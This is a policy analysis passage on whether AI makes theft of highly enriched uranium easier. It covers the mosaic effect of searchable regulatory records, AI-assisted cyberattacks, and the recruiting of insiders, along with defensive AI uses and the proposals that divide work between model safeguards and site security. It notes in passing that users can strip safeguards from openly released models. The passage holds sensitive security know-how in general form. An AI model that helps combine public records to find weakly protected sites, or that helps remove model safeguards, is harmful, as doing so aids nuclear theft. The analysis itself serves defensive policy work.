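| Always finds the weak site | 50% |

The chance of success rises twentyfold from the first row to the last, even though the group is no better at getting past guards. If the weak site is made as secure as the others, or its material is removed, every choice has a 2% chance of success and better information about targets no longer helps the group.

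Real groups would probably gain less than this. Even governments have lacked a full picture of how well each site is protected, and a model cannot find information that nobody has published. Most of the world's HEU is military, and militaries publish very little about their stores. The concern is mainly about civil sites, whose regulators have often published a great deal.

### Public records

Civil nuclear regulators publish licence applications, inspection reports and environmental studies so that residents, journalists and courts can check their work. The Forum notes that this openness may have been less risky when people had to request many of the documents and read them one by one. A machine can now search and combine thousands of them.

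Regulators faced a version of this problem long before modern AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) temporarily closed its online archive after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again in October 2004, to remove documents that might help terrorists. In 2005 the NRC's general counsel and executive director sent the commissioners a review of the law on withholding such documents. *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information* (Cyr and Reyes, 2005) describes the "mosaic" theory, under which an agency may withhold harmless-looking information that becomes dangerous when combined with other information. Courts have accepted this argument, but US agencies use it sparingly.

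The theory is hard to apply in practice. The number of possible pairs among *n* documents is:

*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

An official who reviews 1,900 documents makes 1,900 decisions, but the documents form about 1.8 million pairs and far more combinations of three or more. No staff could check them all. Most combinations reveal nothing, but the official does not know in advance which ones matter.

US practice has also depended on some information being hard to find. According to Cyr and Reyes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) would not normally withhold information that was readily available to the public, because doing so would protect nothing. But it could treat once-public information as no longer public if it had become "practically obscure", for example if it survived only in little-known journals. The NRC's *Withholding of Sensitive Information for Nuclear Power Reactors* still lists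 availability from other sources among the factors that officials weigh. Better search tools leave fewer documents obscure, so information correctly judged obscure in 2005 may now be easy to find.

Secrecy can also hide safety problems from the public. In August 2004 the commission restricted most information about two fuel plants, in Tennessee and Virginia. Both handled HEU for the US Navy and were the country's only Category I fuel plants under the commission's control, according to the Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Dingell, Stupak Applaud NRC for Eliminating Blanket Secrecy Policy* (2007). In March 2006, HEU spilled at the Tennessee plant and could have set off an uncontrolled chain reaction. The commission ordered the company to improve its safety culture but did not publish the order until July 2007 (NRC 2007).

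Once the order was public, six parties asked for a hearing on it. That August the commissioners overturned the restriction, which by then covered about 1,900 documents. They told staff to release the important ones with sensitive passages removed (NRC, 2007).

Similarly, for nearly a decade the commission withheld documents on fire protection and emergency planning at power reactors by default. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) had asked it to stop, according to UCS's *NRC Restores Public Access to Information*. The commission's chairman agreed, and in *Chairman Burns' Remarks on SECY-15-0032* he voted for staff to judge each document individually (Burns, 2015).

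Reviewing documents individually is fairer than blanket secrecy, but machine-assisted searching weakens it more than any other method. A regulator could use AI to look for dangerous combinations of information before publishing, though the results would also need protection. It can do less about documents it has already released, because other people have copies.

Some information has to stay public even if AI can exploit it. Cyr and Reyes cite evacuation routes, which might interest a terrorist but are useless in an emergency if residents do not know them. A sensible regulator would probably be most secretive about how a site guards its material and most open about accidents, fines and its own mistakes. The Tennessee case suggests that security details can often be separated from the rest, since the commission said the order it had kept secret did not identify any current security problem.

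### More cyberattacks

AI-assisted cyberattacks have become a bigger problem in 2026. Speaking in November about software flaws that AI is exposing, Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the most serious short-term risk was a "huge rise in the volume of incidents", which had probably begun in the previous few months (nuclear-news, *Hot fridges, a fake nuclear alert and a $6bn heist*, 2026). *AI-powered malware 'highly likely' to be used to hack UK infrastructure* (Milmo, 2026) reports that his agency thinks it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware against essential British services by 2028. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers have found evidence of Iranian hackers using AI in attacks on critical infrastructure.

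Some attacks have physically harmed energy supplies. *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* (Townsend, 2026) describes one at a small British plant. The type of plant is not public, and there is no public evidence that the hackers used AI.

Pashby (2026), in *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats*, reports that the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), the UK government's public list of the most serious risks to the country, warns of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats at civil nuclear plants. Slides on the website of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear regulator, produced with the cybersecurity company Dragos, also list AI and faked audio or video among the short-term threats.

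None of this is evidence that fissile material has become easier to steal. Nuclear sites commonly isolate their most important control systems from outside networks, and a remote hacker cannot physically remove uranium from a vault. Even an attack that reached a reactor's computers might do less harm than people fear. According to The Record, an earlier edition of the British register listed a controlled shutdown and perhaps a long loss of power as the expected results of such an attack, but did not record any risk of radioactive contamination.

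Disconnecting a site's systems from the internet protects only those systems. Offices, contractors and suppliers need the internet, and they may hold information that the site wants to keep private. A cyberattack could therefore contribute to a theft, but someone would still have to reach the material. Most countries in NTI's index do not require yearly cybersecurity assessments. The rise in attacks is a good reason for more countries to require them, even if power cuts and ransom demands are much more likely than a theft.

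### Staff as a way in

Insiders committed or assisted nearly all the documented thefts of HEU and plutonium, so the use of AI to deceive or recruit staff may be a more serious concern than cyberattack. Isolated computers and strong fences do little to stop an employee who has permission to enter. A group with no contacts at a site has had few ways to find a willing employee, but AI could make it easier to approach many people convincingly.

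AI would not make it safe for a group to approach employees for help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each employee has a 1% chance of agreeing to help and a 20% chance of reporting the approach. A group that contacts ten employees has about a 10% chance of finding a helper and an 89% chance of being reported at least once. Contacting more employees raises both chances. The result depends heavily on whether employees report what they see, which many countries do not require, and whether managers listen.

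Lackner and Kara recommend training staff better and using software that detects fraudulent messages. Neither would have stopped Smirnov, who stole HEU at Podolsk without anybody recruiting him.

### AI for the defenders

Defenders have some advantages in using AI, because they can give a system records that no outsider has, test it for years and run it continuously. For *Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security*, Baweja, Jain and Evans (2025) asked 15 specialists from four US national laboratories where AI would help most. The leading answers were physical monitoring, such as cameras and fence sensors, and cybersecurity. Many also chose insider detection, and one called insiders among the most severe nuclear security concerns in the world. Current methods of detecting insiders rely largely on badge records and camera footage, which did not identify the saboteur at Doel 4 in Belgium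 in 2014.

Cameras are probably the easiest place to start using AI for protection. Guards who watch dozens of screens get tired, and they learn to ignore alarms when animals or bad weather keep setting off the sensors. Software can distinguish real intrusions from these harmless triggers. But one specialist who tested commercial products against simulated intrusions found it difficult to compare their rates of correct detections and false alarms fairly. A system that works well in a shopping centre may not work as well at a nuclear site.

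#### Watching employees

Detecting insiders is harder because there are so few known thefts to learn from. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025) reviews systems that learn an employee's normal pattern of work and flag departures from it. Developers therefore have to test these systems on substitutes that may not resemble a real thief.

Even an accurate system for detecting insider threats would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose a site has 1,000 employees, one employee in 10,000 plans a theft in any year, and the system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would raise about ten false alarms a year and catch a real thief about once every eleven years. Investigators could handle ten cases a year, but after a decade of false alarms they might not take a real one seriously. Employees would also have reason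 to resent the system, and resentful staff are a security problem.

Baweja and her co-authors want people to make the decisions and be able to explain them. They warn that users tend to trust automated systems too much, and that these systems collect private data and give attackers something new to interfere with.

#### Counting the material

Material accounting may be a better use of AI, because it deals with quantities and not with people's behaviour. Every measurement has some error, so a small loss can be invisible in any one check. Over many checks, however, a steady loss grows faster than random error does. If the loss is *m* per check, the random error in each check is *s*, and the errors are independent, then after *n* checks:

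total loss / total error = (*m* / *s*) × √*n*

Suppose a plant loses 30 grams a week and its weekly measurement has a typical error of 50 grams. In the first week, the loss is smaller than the error. After 25 weeks, the loss totals 750 grams and the typical error in that total is 250 grams, so the loss is three times the error and hard to explain as chance.

Ordinary statistics can do this much, although the formula fails if the errors all lean the same way, as they would with a badly adjusted scale. AI might also learn what is normal at a particular plant, such as which materials usually move together and when, and so flag unusual transactions sooner. Baweja and colleagues report that researchers have tried this on accounting records, and that the IAEA uses AI to create realistic artificial records for training and research. None of this works without good digital records, which the sites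 with the worst security may well lack. The review recommends keeping traditional accounting alongside the AI, in case the system fails or somebody tampers with it.

#### Satellites, trade records and practice attacks

AI can also search satellite images and trade records for signs of a secret enrichment plant. Montgomery considers this a promising use, but it does more to prevent production than theft. Satellite images can show a new building or trucks outside a tunnel at Isfahan, but they could not have shown the HEU that Smirnov took home. Trade records are also little help against theft, because a thief doesn't need an export licence.

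Sites can also use AI to test their own defences. Some of the US specialists suggested having it write varied scenarios for exercises, including attacks that guards might not expect. Another suggestion was to compare AI with human staff to see where it helps and where it gets in the way. Others doubted that language models would be useful. One saw "no clear use case", and several worried about invented facts. They gave these opinions in August 2025, and models have improved considerably since. Some mistakes are also acceptable when a model writes exercises, because experts can discard a silly scenario. The results of a good exercise are sensitive, though, so a site should not run one on an ordinary commercial chatbot.

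#### Attack against defence

Whether AI helps thieves or guards more is unknown, but Bunn's 2006 example gives a sense of the stakes. Suppose AI makes thefts by both outsiders and insiders 50% more likely to succeed, while better monitoring halves insiders' chances. Both figures are made up for illustration.

| Case | Chance that an attempt gets material | Chance of an attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|
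| Bunn's example | 0.20 | 29% |
| AI helps thieves | 0.27 | 37% |
| AI helps guards | 0.16 | 23% |
| AI helps both | 0.20 | 29% |

The two effects almost cancel in the last row, but in practice they are unlikely to happen at the same time or in the same places. A group can start using a new model on the day of its release, while a nuclear site has to buy, test and approve a system first. Sites in rich countries with good security would probably get the defensive tools long before a neglected research institute did, and thieves would have more reason to target the institute.

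### Restricting models or strengthening sites

Both AI companies and nuclear sites could act, and the main proposals divide the work differently.

| Proposal | Who argues for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Build safeguards into AI models | Lackner and Kara, as part of a shared effort | Users can remove them from openly released models |
| Control exports of powerful models | David Allison and Herzog, if AI improves quickly | Many countries and companies make models |
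| Strengthen sites and protect their information | Frontier Model Forum, Lackner and Kara | Slow, and dependent on each government |
| Hold regular private talks between the two fields | Frontier Model Forum, Lackner and Kara | Neither side can share everything it knows |

Safeguards on models are quick to introduce, and Anthropic already uses a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons. Theft is harder to screen for than weapon design. The Frontier Model Forum points out that little of the relevant knowledge is dangerous on its own. A journalist, a worried resident and a thief might all ask about the same public inspection report. Developers also cannot easily learn which facts are sensitive, because governments keep that secret. The Forum mentions removing certain information from models as another option, but says how well this works is still an open research question.

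Lackner and Kara want developers to stop their models from reconstructing private information about nuclear sites. But they expect the nuclear sector to do most of the work, partly because anyone can disable the safeguards on an openly released model. The Forum similarly suggests that testing and strengthening sites may be a better focus than limiting what models can do.

This conclusion suits the Forum's members because it gives most of the cost and responsibility to others, but it is probably right. Stronger protection works against thieves whichever AI model they use, if any, and governments have a limited number of buildings to protect. Developers are still responsible for taking cheap precautions, especially while some sites remain poorly protected.

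The best argument for doing both is that AI is changing faster than international rules on nuclear security. Lackner and Kara argue that fixed checklists cannot keep up with AI. When the IAEA revises INFCIRC/225, it could advise governments to require nuclear sites to review their cybersecurity, suppliers and published information whenever AI capabilities change substantially.

Outsiders may struggle to judge how well any of this works. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* says the group will publish material only after experts have reviewed it, because details could help an attacker or draw attention to the idea. That is reasonable for details of possible attacks, but companies could still publish whether they have tested for this risk, who ran the tests and whether the results changed what they released.
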